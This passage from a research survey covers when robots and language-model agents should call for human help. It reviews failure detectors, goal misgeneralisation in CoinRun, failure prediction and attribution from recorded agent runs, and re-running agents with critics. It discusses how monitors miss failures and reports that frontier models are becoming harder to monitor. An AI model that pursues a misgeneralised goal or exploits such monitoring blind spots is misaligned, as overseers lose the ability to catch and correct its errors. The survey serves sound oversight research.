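Asking for help when policies disagree led to the most interventions, partly because policies can favour different ways of picking up a cup that would all work, so the robot asks for help it doesn't need. The new method's figures make it look somewhat better than it is, since each question counts as a single step of help. A question may take only a few seconds to answer, but under Hoque and colleagues' formula, the interruption can be a greater burden than answering.

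### Detecting failure while the robot is moving

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. These models often plan a short sequence of movements at a time. *SAFE* (2025) introduced a small detector that reads such a model's internal activity and scores each planned movement before the robot makes it.

According to *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026), SAFE often raises the alarm too early or too late because its training labels mark every moment of a failed attempt as a failure, including the beginning, when the robot was still doing well. *Learn then Bet* has a similar problem because its labels apply to whole runs. Ma and colleagues instead went through the recordings frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly went off course.

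Such labelling is slow, so they first trained their detector on rough warning signs that a computer can measure, such as a mismatch between consecutive plans or unusually small or large movements. People then labelled only the attempts the detector was least certain about. In tests with three models, each making 500 attempts at ten long tasks in a simulator, this improved the detection of failed attempts and of the moment when the failure began.

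Even the improved label may come too late for a helper, because it often marks a visible failure such as missing an object or getting stuck. Ciftci and colleagues' hammer experiment suggests that the right time to help can be earlier, while the gripper is lining up. Nobody responded to the alarms in Ma and colleagues' tests, so the results concern detection only. Like ThriftyDAgger, *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm when either of two scores passes its threshold. This can catch more failures than one score alone, but it also includes the false alarms from both.

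In *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026), a human operator helps a two-armed robot that folds towels, packs boxes and sorts objects. A monitor compares the camera images and the planned movement with those from successful past attempts, and switches control to the operator after two poor matches in a row. Once the operator has fixed the problem, the monitor returns control to the robot.

They measured the robot's success working alone after two rounds of learning from these interventions, with 25 attempts at each of seven tasks. Average success rose from 30.9% to 80.0% with automatic handovers. It reached 68.6% when the operator chose when to take over and hand back, and 56.0% when the robot instead learned from ten extra full demonstrations per task. Automatic handovers also required less of the operator's time at the controls (123 seconds per task, compared with 180). Tang and Zhi attribute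 the advantage over manual switching to operators' tendency to keep control after the problem is fixed, which fills the training data with movements the robot already knew. If they are right, the result is better evidence about when to stop helping than about when to start.

They tested the timing of calls separately, on opening the lid of a box. In ten attempts they moved the box by 5 cm to make the robot fail, and in ten they left it alone. The monitor called the operator in all ten disturbed attempts and in none of the undisturbed ones. LazyDAgger caught four of the ten disturbances and raised false alarms in eight undisturbed attempts, while a novelty-based method caught eight and raised nine false alarms. However, a call counted as correct up to three seconds after the robot had missed its grasp, so a correct call could come too late to prevent the failure. With only ten undisturbed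 attempts, the monitor's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as one in four.

Other recent systems time the handover differently. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the operator sees a preview of the robot's planned path and can take over before it moves, but has to keep watching. *Assistron* (2026) hands control to a person whenever the robot goes from reaching for an object to handling it. This rule works like an importance score, and it calls the person even when the robot would have managed alone. In *Body and Soul* (2026), the helper is a vision-language model rather than a person. It first rewords the instruction and normally takes over only after two failures at the same stage, such as two missed grasps. Waiting for a second failure avoids unnecessary takeovers when a missed grasp is harmless, but it would be a poor rule when a single failure can cause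 damage, such as when the robot is carrying glass.

### When the agent has learned the wrong goal

An agent may need help most in a situation unlike its training, where its scores are least reliable. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied this in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent jumped over it and ran on to the right-hand wall. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting.

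The researchers let the agent ask for help when its action probabilities suggested that it was unsure. The helper was a program trained on levels with the coin in random places. Across 1,000 levels, five versions of this rule all did better than no help, with no significant difference between them. But the agent rarely asked when it came to the coin, and mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had made the mistake.

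Asking at random worked better than all five rules. Random requests were spread over the level, so the helper could often steer the agent before it passed the coin. The researchers also tried a detector of unusual situations. It did about as well as random asking when it used the agent's internal representation of the scene, but its requests had no apparent connection to the coin.

To find out why, they trained two programs on the new levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. One received the game's images and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation and asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. The agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, since running right had always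 been enough, and no threshold on its internal scores could have fixed that. Both trained programs did better than even the helper playing alone, so good timing was possible with the right information.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, ran a much larger comparison, with 23 methods in 19 environments that included mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. Each agent had mastered its training tasks and then faced unfamiliar ones, with a program acting as the expert. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random was among the most successful methods. Many of the methods are variations on one another, so small differences in performance could have split the wins among them. Even so, the results are a reason not to choose a score just because it worked well elsewhere.

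Poor thresholds were not the main problem. The researchers chose them through a rehearsal in which a weakened copy of the agent asked the agent itself for help, but choosing them with full knowledge of the test conditions made little difference in most environments. Replacing the whole rule with one learned under test conditions brought large gains in 10 of the 19 environments. Rules that used the raw observations did better than rules limited to the agent's internal information in 15 of the 19, which fits the findings from CoinRun.

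Random asking would look much worse with a human helper. If an agent asked at random on 20 of 100 steps, the person would take over about 16 separate times, usually for a single step. If each switch takes as much time as ten actions, Hoque and colleagues' formula gives a burden of 180, compared with 30 for one intervention of 20 steps. Trinh and colleagues counted only the share of steps with help, and Danesh and colleagues applied a fixed penalty per step, so neither comparison includes switching time. Random asking is still a useful baseline, because a score that can't beat it at the same number of requests does not identify the important moments.

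### How people react to the scores

People who can see an agent's scores may not use them as the designer intended. Huang and colleagues proposed showing people the states a policy treats as critical before they start supervising it, and tested the idea in two online studies.

In the first, 72 people judged a policy for playing Pong. Some were told only that it won 95% of the time, and the rest saw a set of its critical states, usually with one deliberate flaw. Trust fell sharply when the policy made a wrong move in a critical state. It did not fall significantly when an important state was missing from the set, although a supervisor most needs to notice such gaps. People were also too ready to intervene. Almost half of those who saw a flawless set said they would take control in a critical situation even though they had just seen the policy handle a similar one correctly.

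The second study used two driving policies, one of which failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Sixty people saw either ten critical states from each policy, a one-minute recording of each, or a set of random states. Those who saw critical states said they would take control significantly more often from the worse policy than from the better one, while the other two groups did not. They also reported trusting the worse policy less, but that difference wasn't significant. Compared with the other groups, they were less inclined to take control from either policy. That saves effort with a good policy but could be dangerous with a bad one. Since nobody actually drove, the study can't show which effect would matter more.

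Seeing an agent's uncertainty can change what people try to achieve. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015), 51 people trained an agent to play Tetris by pressing one key for good moves and another for bad ones. One group saw only the game, another also saw a bar chart of the agent's uncertainty, and a third saw a chart of the number of lines the agent had cleared.

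The uncertainty chart drew 3.9 times more feedback than the plain game, but the agents ended up clearing 645 lines per game on average, compared with 927 for the plain game and 1,242 for the performance chart. These differences were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that the uncertainty chart made the agents worse, but the extra feedback brought no visible benefit.

A likely explanation is that people gave feedback just to lower the uncertainty bar. The bar was high when the agent had received no feedback in similar situations, so pressing either key would lower it, whether or not the feedback was right. To test this, the researchers took the records of people who had seen only the game and added random feedback at a quarter of the moments that had none. Agents trained on the altered records did about as badly as those in the uncertainty group. A reviewer who sees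 a count of unresolved flags could be similarly tempted to clear flags without checking them.

### What human helpers add to the evidence

Experiments with programs as helpers make it practical to compare thousands of rules, and they can show whether a score picks better moments than chance. In the formula for the value of a review, they help estimate q, the chance that the agent is wrong, and L, the loss at stake. The recovery rate r, the disruption rate d and the cost of the reviewer's time c depend on the person, and a program that always gives good advice instantly makes all three look better than they would be with a human reviewer.

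The experiments with people give the best evidence about c. Participants found nearly twice as many card pairs with ThriftyDAgger as with SafeDAgger, an effect of badly timed calls that no simulated teacher would have revealed. For simple physical tasks, r is probably high, because operators can usually see that a ring is jammed and know how to free it. A reviewer who has to judge a command in a long software run doesn't have that advantage. The disruption rate, d, is the least certain, because these experiments mostly compare overall success rates and don't identify the attempts that would have succeeded without help. Huang and colleagues' participants readily took control from a policy that was playing correctly, which suggests that d may not be negligible.

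## Predicting failure from recorded runs of language-model agents

Most of the evidence on language-model agents comes from runs that had already finished, whereas researchers can study help for a robot arm as it happens, because the arm can wait while a person decides whether to help. In one common design, researchers collect thousands of finished runs and label each one a success or a failure. They then compute a score from only the beginning of each run, such as the first five steps, and test whether it separates the runs that later failed from those that succeeded. In the other common design, they give a judge, usually another language model, the whole record of a failed run and ask it to name the step that caused the failure.

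Both designs let a researcher try a new score on old records without running the agent again, but their results are easy to misread.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

Many published monitors have AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) suspected that monitors with these high scores mostly recognise hard tasks and are much worse at recognising runs that are going wrong.

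Their example uses two coding tasks from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Suppose a predictor uses nothing from the run itself. It gives every run of the easy task a 0.1 chance of failure and every run of the hard task a 0.9 chance. The 20 runs contain ten failures and ten successes, which makes 100 failure-success pairs:

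| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Which has the higher score? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | The failure | 81 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | The success | 0 |

The AUROC is 90 out of 100, or 0.900. Within each task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.500, the same as guessing.

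An alarm that goes off whenever the score exceeds 0.5 will go off on all ten runs of the hard task, including the one that succeeds. The false-alarm rate is 10% across both tasks but 100% on the hard task. The same can happen with a threshold calibrated on a mixture of tasks, as in *E-valuator*, because the limit on false alarms holds only for the mixture as a whole. Most of the false alarms may still occur on successful runs of hard tasks.

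Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues split the overall figure into two parts:

overall AUROC = w × (within-task AUROC) + (1 − w) × (between-task AUROC)

Here w is the share of failure-success pairs in which both runs come from the same model attempting the same task. It is 0.18 in the Django example but shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows, and it was below 0.0007 in the collections studied. If a monitor improved from guessing to perfect ranking within every task while its ranking of different tasks stayed the same, its overall AUROC would therefore rise by less than 0.0004.

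### What early monitors detect

The largest collection held 80,036 coding runs by three Llama models. The difficulty-only predictor scored each run by how often the same model had failed its other attempts at the same task. The researchers compared this predictor with a monitor trained on the agent's behaviour, including error messages, repetition and choice of tools.

| Information used | Overall AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
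|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Task difficulty only | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The study also tested other monitors, since its own might have been weak. EarlyEval, a system designed to predict failure early, reached an overall AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, but its within-task AUROC over the first five steps ranged from 0.45 to 0.52. The study also looked for signs of failure in the internal activity of two open models, where within-task AUROC averaged about 0.51. For one model, the test was precise enough to rule out an early signal with an AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not a weaker one.

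Some earlier studies gave their monitors information that would not be available during a live run. A monitor called Automata scored 0.630 when tested a quarter of the way through each run, but finding that point requires knowing how long the run will last. At a fixed turn that gave it a similar amount to read, it scored 0.566. Predicting from final length alone scored 0.614, so a large part of Automata's apparent skill probably came from this leaked information about length.

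The overall figure is still useful. Researchers can calculate a within-task AUROC only where the same agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, which happened in between 22% and 41% of the model-task combinations in the main collections. If the agent always fails at a task, only the task's difficulty can be predicted. A team with one run on each of 100 tasks, and time to inspect ten, may do well to pick the ten hardest tasks. But the overall figure cannot justify interrupting a run because of something the agent has just done.

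Difficulty is also harder to estimate without previous attempts at the same task, which the 0.945 figure relies on. Predicting failure from the task's wording and its software project gave an overall AUROC of about 0.60 in one collection and 0.62 in another. In a third, using difficulty grades and subject labels supplied by the benchmark's designers gave 0.83.

### Later steps and weaker agents

The within-task signal grows as a run continues. Short runs drop out of the later measurements, which alone could have produced the increase, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed a fixed set of 63,657 runs that all lasted at least ten turns. Within-task AUROC for these runs rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. In another collection, of runs by the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, within-task AUROC stayed at chance even after 20 turns.

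Failures were harder to predict in stronger agents. Across 17 models, the correlation between capability and within-task AUROC was −0.66. The AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Each model's AUROC is a rough estimate because there were only about 60 failure-success pairs per model, but the Llama models followed the same pattern, with an AUROC after ten turns of 0.636 for the smallest and 0.569 for the largest.

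The models differ in more than capability, so this correlation doesn't establish the cause. Weak agents may fail visibly, by repeating themselves or collecting error messages, while strong agents may fail by taking wrong actions that look sensible. If so, a monitor could lose the signs it relies on when a team upgrades its agent. The concern extends to deliberate oversight, since *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

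### When it pays to stop a run

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated an agent with a fixed token budget to find out how good a monitor would have to be. At each step of the simulation, a rule picks a task and draws one of its recorded runs at random. The agent spends the tokens that run used and gets its result. If a monitor stops the run after five turns, the agent saves the tokens the rest of the run would have used but loses the solution if the run would have succeeded.

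They then simulated monitors of known skill and added them to a rule that already favoured tasks with a good chance of success relative to the tokens they required. With a budget of 10 million tokens, a monitor increased the number of solved tasks only when its within-task AUROC reached about 0.84. With 5 million tokens, it needed about 0.93. Real early monitors had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.55. In a second collection, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets from 2 to 10 million tokens, and began to help only at 25 million. This is probably because the rule already avoids tasks that are likely to fail, which leaves fewer failing runs for a monitor to stop.

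These break-even points apply to stopping runs. Calling a person could be worthwhile even with a less accurate monitor, because a reviewer might rescue a run that would produce nothing if stopped, and a false alarm may take a few minutes of the reviewer's time instead of losing a finished task. How much less accurate the monitor can be depends on the recovery rate, the disruption rate and the cost of the reviewer's time. Recordings of agents working alone contain none of these.

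Knowing which tasks are hard was much more useful in the simulation. With 2 million tokens, one of the two open models solved 53 tasks when it took them in turn, 162 when the rule used the other model's record of success and failure, and 173 when the rule used the first model's own true success rates. The rule also used each task's average token use, which the researchers took from the complete records and a real team wouldn't know in advance. In one collection, where the borrowed record came from different agents and a different setting, using it to estimate difficulty led to fewer solved tasks than starting with no estimates (46 compared with 52).

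A team could likewise allocate its reviewers by task difficulty, requiring more approvals on hard tasks or giving those tasks to a stronger agent. But a task's difficulty doesn't help a reviewer choose which steps to read in a 200-step run.

### What the agent's stated confidence adds

If the agent could detect when its run was going badly, it could supply the missing information itself. Lin and colleagues tested this alongside their survey of methods. At every step, they asked the agent for the probability that it would eventually succeed, then compared its answers with the outcomes.

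Their main measure is a calibration error computed across the whole run. They sort all the answers into ten groups by stated probability. For each group, they take the difference between the average stated probability and the share of answers that came from successful runs, then average these differences, weighted by group size. A perfect score is zero. They recommend also reporting the AUROC, breaking the errors down by step, and comparing every score with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far.

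The agent performed two kinds of task. In HotpotQA, it answered questions by combining facts from several articles, in at most six steps. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, it had up to 50 steps. The table gives the AUROC for classifying answers as coming from successful or failed runs.

| Score | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 0.591 | 0.533 | 0.293 |
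| Product of confidence in each step so far | 0.630 | 0.732 | 0.662 |
| Number of steps so far | 0.562 | 0.755 | 0.768 |

On HotpotQA, the product of the agent's confidence in each step gave the best ranking. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, both confidence scores beat the step count, which did no better than guessing because nearly all the runs were short. On ALFWorld, the step count gave the best ranking, although for Qwen its lead over the product was too small to be reliable. Llama's stated chance of success did worse than guessing there because it tended to be higher in the runs that failed.

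Step count predicts failure well on ALFWorld because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue to the limit. It also partly measures task difficulty. Qwen averaged 16 steps and succeeded 97% of the time on the easiest type of chore, compared with 46 steps and 14% on the hardest. A reviewer can't use the count to tell which of two runs at step 20 is more likely to fail. The AUROCs in the table mix different tasks, so the confidence scores may also predict failure partly because they track difficulty.

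Recalibration cut Llama's calibration error from 0.650 to less than 0.001 but didn't make its scores useful. The AUROC was still only 0.498, no better than chance, and the adjusted score was close to the average success rate at every step. Lin and colleagues compared only these simple scores, so the results don't show how well sampled disagreement, token probabilities or specially trained estimators would do.

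Averaging over the whole run also hid a large change in the agent's confidence. On ALFWorld, Qwen's stated chance of success was 12 percentage points too low during the first ten steps and 42 points too high during the last ten. Llama was overconfident throughout, by 30 points early on and 83 points at the end. In all four combinations of model and task, the agent was overconfident at late steps. An alert triggered by the agent's stated doubt would therefore tend not to fire in long runs that are about to fail.

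The agents were also confident when they first went wrong. ALFWorld includes a planner that can compute the shortest remaining route to the goal, so the researchers counted a step as an error if it made that route longer. The first error came about a third of the way through the run for Qwen and a fifth of the way for Llama, and both models' average confidence in that step was about 85%. In roughly six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been, but at most one in ten succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps used up in repairing the damage, though errors may also be more common in tasks the agent was unlikely to finish anyway.

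Judging from the reported success rates, about a quarter of Qwen's failed runs never included a step that took the agent further from its goal. In those runs, the agent didn't make enough progress. A reviewer could still have helped, but would have found nothing by searching for the first wrong move.

### Naming the step that caused the failure

Once a run has failed, the task is to find where it went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the dataset that most research on this problem uses. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents, each labeled with the agent responsible and the decisive step.

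They define a decisive error much as Qi and colleagues define a critical one, as the earliest mistake whose correction would rescue the run if everything afterwards went right. Taken literally, this definition nearly always selects the first mistake, even if it was harmless or an agent soon repaired it, because the rest of the run is assumed to go right. In practice the annotators looked for the most serious mistake, which is closer to what a reviewer needs but relies more on the annotators' judgement. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers.

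*DCFA* (2026) compares marking the decisive error in a run with marking every error, as the TRAIL dataset does, and with marking errors that set off a chain of later mistakes, as AgentErrorBench does. It favours the decisive error as the most useful target for repairs. The dataset in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) marks three moments in each run: the decisive error, the point after which the agent could not in practice recover, and the first visible sign of trouble. In live review, an alarm at the first visible sign is too late if the agent can no longer recover in practice.

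Zhang, Feng and colleagues also built a much larger dataset of 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps. Their target is the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that was never repaired, so harmless early mistakes don't count. In one run, an agent planning a trip recorded a hotel's nightly price as the total for two nights. A later check corrected the budget for food and activities but not the hotel cost, so the mistake remained in the final plan. Half of the decisive steps came at least 48 steps before the end of the run.

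Even people often disagree about such long records. When two annotators independently labelled the same run, they chose the same step 40% of the time, and their answers were more than 20 steps apart in 38% of cases. Experts settled the disagreements and removed unclear cases, but when a method picks a different step from the final label, its choice may sometimes still be defensible.

### How accurate the judges have become

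In the first tests on Who&When, GPT-4o used three methods to locate the decisive step. The best was to read the record one step at a time and stop at the first mistake, but it succeeded in only 14% of runs. When GPT-4o read the whole record at once, it named the responsible agent in 54% of runs but located the decisive step less often than random guessing would.

Later methods organise the record before judging it. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, start from the wrong result and trace back to the steps that supplied the information behind it. They also look for loops in which the agents keep trying the same thing. This leaves at most four candidates, and a language model judges which correction would have saved the run. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, trace the instructions agents pass to each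 other and the distinctive numbers and names that reappear later, then show the judge mainly the steps these links connect. For long runs, Zhang, Feng and colleagues have a model pick out suspicious steps and then check whether the error was already present in the instructions the agent received.

| Method | Who&When, short runs (about 9 steps) | Who&When, long runs (about 52 steps) | LongRCA Bench (about 156 steps) |
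|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19% | 4% | – |
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues, one step at a time | 20% | 8% | – |
| Liao and colleagues | 50% | 33% | – |
| Luo and colleagues | 52% | 33% | 22–24% |
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues | – | – | 24% |

The table gives the share of runs in which each method found the exact step. The methods used different language models and were not all given the same information. Luo and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer to each Who&When task, while Liao and colleagues did not. Who&When has only 58 long runs, so the 3.45-percentage-point lead that Liao and colleagues report on them over the previous best method amounts to about two runs.

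Published scores also depend a good deal on the setup. The published results for a method called CHIEF work out to finding the faulty step in about 40% of all Who&When runs. When Luo and colleagues ran CHIEF with two other language models, it found the step in 29% and 32% of runs, even though they supplied the tasks' correct answers.

Giving a language-model judge more text does not necessarily help it find the step that caused a failure. Luo and colleagues tested one model on the Who&When runs. It identified the exact step in 47% of runs when given the records they had selected and organised, but in 39% when given the full text of every step. The shorter input was also cheaper.

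An approximate answer can still save a human analyst a lot of time. On LongRCA Bench, the best result from Luo and colleagues was within five steps of the official answer in 36% of runs. An analyst who read the chosen step and the five on either side would read about 7% of an average record. Those steps are a good place to start looking, but the error is somewhere else in about two-thirds of runs.

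None of these methods is a live alarm, because the judges read each record to the end. Both datasets also contain only failed runs, so the results don't show how often a judge would flag a harmless step in a successful run. The full-disk run would not be in either dataset, because it passed its test. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) comes closer to a live score by assigning a reward to every step and picking out the step with the lowest reward. A monitor might compute those rewards as the agent works, but it would need a threshold, since the lowest reward isn't known until the run ends.

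### What a recording leaves out

When annotators call a step decisive, they are judging what would have happened if it had been corrected, without testing the correction. The final check that Liao and colleagues use has the same limitation, because a language model only predicts how the corrected run would go. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether correcting the steps they identify would make the tasks succeed.

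An early warning can be accurate even when a reviewer could not have prevented the failure. If one agent is editing the wrong file and another needs a password that nobody on the team has, both records may show a high risk score followed by a failure, but only the first run was worth a reviewer's time. A researcher can tell the two cases apart only by re-running them with a change.

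## Re-running language-model agents to measure what an intervention changes

To measure what help at a particular step would have achieved, researchers return the agent and its environment to that step, give the help, let the agent finish, and compare the new result with the original one. They must be able to restore the environment exactly, so most of the experiments take place in simulated homes, shops and apps. Because an agent may do better or worse the second time by chance, researchers should also rerun it from the same step without help, as a control.

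Some researchers compare whole runs with and without a monitor that can step in. This shows whether the monitor is worth using, but not whether it stepped in at the best moment. To find that moment, researchers have to branch the same run at many steps.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues compared whole runs. They trained a small language model, the critic, to predict whether a run would fail, and its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it hadn't seen. When the critic's predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action so that the agent could try again, or left the action in place and added a warning that it might lead to failure. The system could intervene up to three times per run.

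The researchers tried both interventions with the critic's original scores and with recalibrated ones, for four versions in total. The table gives success rates without the critic and with the best of the four.

| Benchmark | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
| GAIA (assistant tasks using the web and other tools) | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
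| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

The critic lowered MiniMax's success rate on HotpotQA by about 26 percentage points. Its largest benefit was a 2.8-point gain for Qwen on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed without the critic. That gain is close to the smallest effect the experiment could detect.

On HotpotQA, the critic turned success into failure only in runs where the agent, left alone, would have answered correctly within its first two steps. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. Qwen immediately identified Laurie Metcalf, but the critic intervened and Qwen started searching. The search triggered another intervention, and Qwen ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax, the share of HotpotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

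The critic's timing was only slightly better than chance. In a separate comparison on HotpotQA, Qwen succeeded 57% of the time alone, 51% with the critic, and 49% when the system intervened equally often at random moments. Allowing interventions only after step 5 gave 53%. On ALFWorld, the same delay eliminated Qwen's gain, so delaying interventions is not always safer.

More detailed feedback also had mixed effects. When the agent's own model explained what might be wrong, Qwen's success rate on HotpotQA rose from 49.7% with the standard warning to 54.0%, still below its rate without the critic. MiniMax's success rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

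### The break-even failure rate

Let p be the share of runs that fail without help. With r and d as the recovery and disruption rates, recoveries add p·r to the success rate and disruptions subtract (1 − p)·d, so

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The intervention helps when p·r is greater than (1 − p)·d, or equivalently when

p > d / (r + d)

This is the value of a review, measured over whole runs. It weights rescued and spoiled runs equally and excludes the reviewer's time.

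In one set of 100 HotpotQA questions, Qwen answered 58 correctly without help. The critic recovered 7 of the 42 failures and turned 11 of the 58 successes into failures, so r was 17% and d was 19%. At these rates, the critic would break even if Qwen failed on 53% of questions. Qwen failed on only 42%, so the number of correct answers fell from 58 to 54.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a pilot before using a critic. In the pilot, a team runs 50 to 100 tasks with and without interventions, estimates p, r and d, and uses the critic only if p exceeds the break-even point by a safety margin. The researchers also advise against intervening in the first two steps.

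In the 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, the recovery rate r was 12% and the disruption rate d was 56%, so the break-even failure rate was 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. Qwen failed 89% of the time, so the formula predicts that the critic would improve results by about 4.5 points (10.7 from recoveries minus 6.2 from disruptions). The best version gained 2.8 points on the full set of 202 tasks, so the prediction from the pilot had the right direction but was too high.

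The agent fails 89% of the time, so there are few successes from which to estimate d. The published percentages are consistent with three runs of each of the 50 tasks and 16 successes, nine of which the critic turned into failures. That leaves a plausible range for d of about 33% to 77%, which would put the break-even point between 73% and 87%.

Within a single pilot, a team learns no more from the condition than from comparing the two success rates, because p, r and d come from the same counts. The break-even point adds information only if r and d stay the same when the failure rate changes, and there is a good reason they might not.

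If an agent succeeds half the time on every task and an intervention does nothing, comparing two runs of each task would suggest that the intervention recovers half the failures (r) and spoils half the successes (d), with a break-even point of 50%. Applying those rates to harder tasks, where the agent fails 90% of the time, would give a predicted gain of 40 percentage points. The real gain would be zero, because r would fall to 10% and d would rise to 90%. A team should therefore repeat the pilot whenever the agent or the type of task changes. Vasudev and colleagues likewise expect estimates from one type of task to transfer poorly to another.

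The paper's figures for each model show how hard recovery and disruption rates are to measure reliably. An appendix lists 58 recoveries and only 13 disruptions for GLM across HotpotQA and GAIA, which would mean a clear improvement, but GLM's success rate did not rise on either benchmark.

### What a perfect critic could add

A critic that predicted failure perfectly would intervene only in runs that were going to fail, so d would be zero and the gain would be p·r. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this maximum gain on HotpotQA at 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Most failures would remain even with perfect prediction, because these interventions rarely turn a failing run into a successful one. More effective interventions would raise the maximum gain.

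Running the agent twice and always keeping the better result would gain 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points. This avoids disrupting a run, but someone has to recognise the better result. In 19 cases where one run succeeded and the other failed, the critic chose correctly nine times. The approach also suits answering questions better than making payments or deleting data, because the rejected run must have no lasting effects.

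### Trying help at every step

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, branched runs at every step except the last. They started with 1,864 runs by two agents, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on ALFWorld, on an online shopping simulator called WebShop, and on AppWorld, where the agent writes code to operate simulated apps. From each step, they tried four kinds of help:

- The agent's own model reflects on how far the work has come and what is still missing.
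- A critic checks the work in a copy of the environment and suggests a corrected next action if it finds a problem.
- A stronger model chooses the next action.
- An adviser compares the run with notes on the agent's past failures, then writes a diagnosis and suggests what to do next.

This produced about 82,000 continuations, or roughly 44 per original run. The researchers also calculated 14 uncertainty estimates at every step, including token probabilities, entropies and the model's own judgement of whether its action was right.

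On AppWorld, a classifier that combined all 14 uncertainty estimates over a finished run detected failures with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. Uncertainty therefore indicated moderately well which runs had failed, but very poorly where help would have been useful.

To test this, the researchers ranked the steps of each failed run by the agent's uncertainty and by how much help at that step improved the result. They then measured the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. With the adviser's help, the best of the 14 uncertainty estimates had a median correlation of only 0.15. Every estimate had a negative correlation in at least a quarter of the runs. In those runs, help tended to improve the result more at steps where the agent was less uncertain.

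The model's judgement of its own action was the best estimate for locating helpful steps. But it was one of the weakest at detecting Gemma's failed runs and slightly worse than chance at detecting Qwen's, so a team that chose its score by AUROC would probably have rejected it.

The best moment to intervene also depended on the kind of help. The four kinds overlapped moderately in which runs they could rescue, but hardly at all in which steps were best, with average correlations between 0.02 and 0.19. A step where a stronger model should take over may therefore be a poor place for the agent to reflect.

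In recoverable runs, help was most useful in the middle of the run, while the step judged with hindsight to be the first error was in the last third. The first mistake was therefore not usually the best moment to help. Help at steps judged wrong also gained less than help at steps judged correct. This may be because help came after the agent had carried out the step, so a message in the middle of the run could prevent a later mistake, but after a mistake the agent had to repair it.

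### The Value of Steering monitor

Li and colleagues used the re-runs to train a monitor called Value of Steering. It estimates the quantity that a reviewer would want to know at each step t:

V(t) = expected score with help after step t − score without help

The monitor represents each step by its 14 uncertainty estimates, its position in the run, and how the estimates compare with those at other steps. The comparison uses all steps in a finished run but only earlier steps in an ongoing one. A regression model then learns from the re-runs to predict the measured gain from these features. Its training data include successful runs, where help can only leave the score unchanged or lower it.

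A threshold limits how often the monitor disturbs runs that are going well. The researchers set the threshold from the highest prediction in each successful training run, as in *E-valuator*, but without a formal guarantee. With a limit of 10%, the highest prediction reaches the threshold in only one in ten of these runs. They try limits of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% and keep the one that gives the best average score in training.

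In live use, the monitor gives help at the first step, from the third onwards, where the predicted gain reaches the threshold. Alternatively, it can wait until a run has finished, pick the step with the highest predicted gain and, if that gain is large enough, return the agent to that step before anyone accepts the result. In the main tests, it intervenes at most once per run. It always uses the adviser's help, because choosing between the four kinds of help brought no overall improvement.

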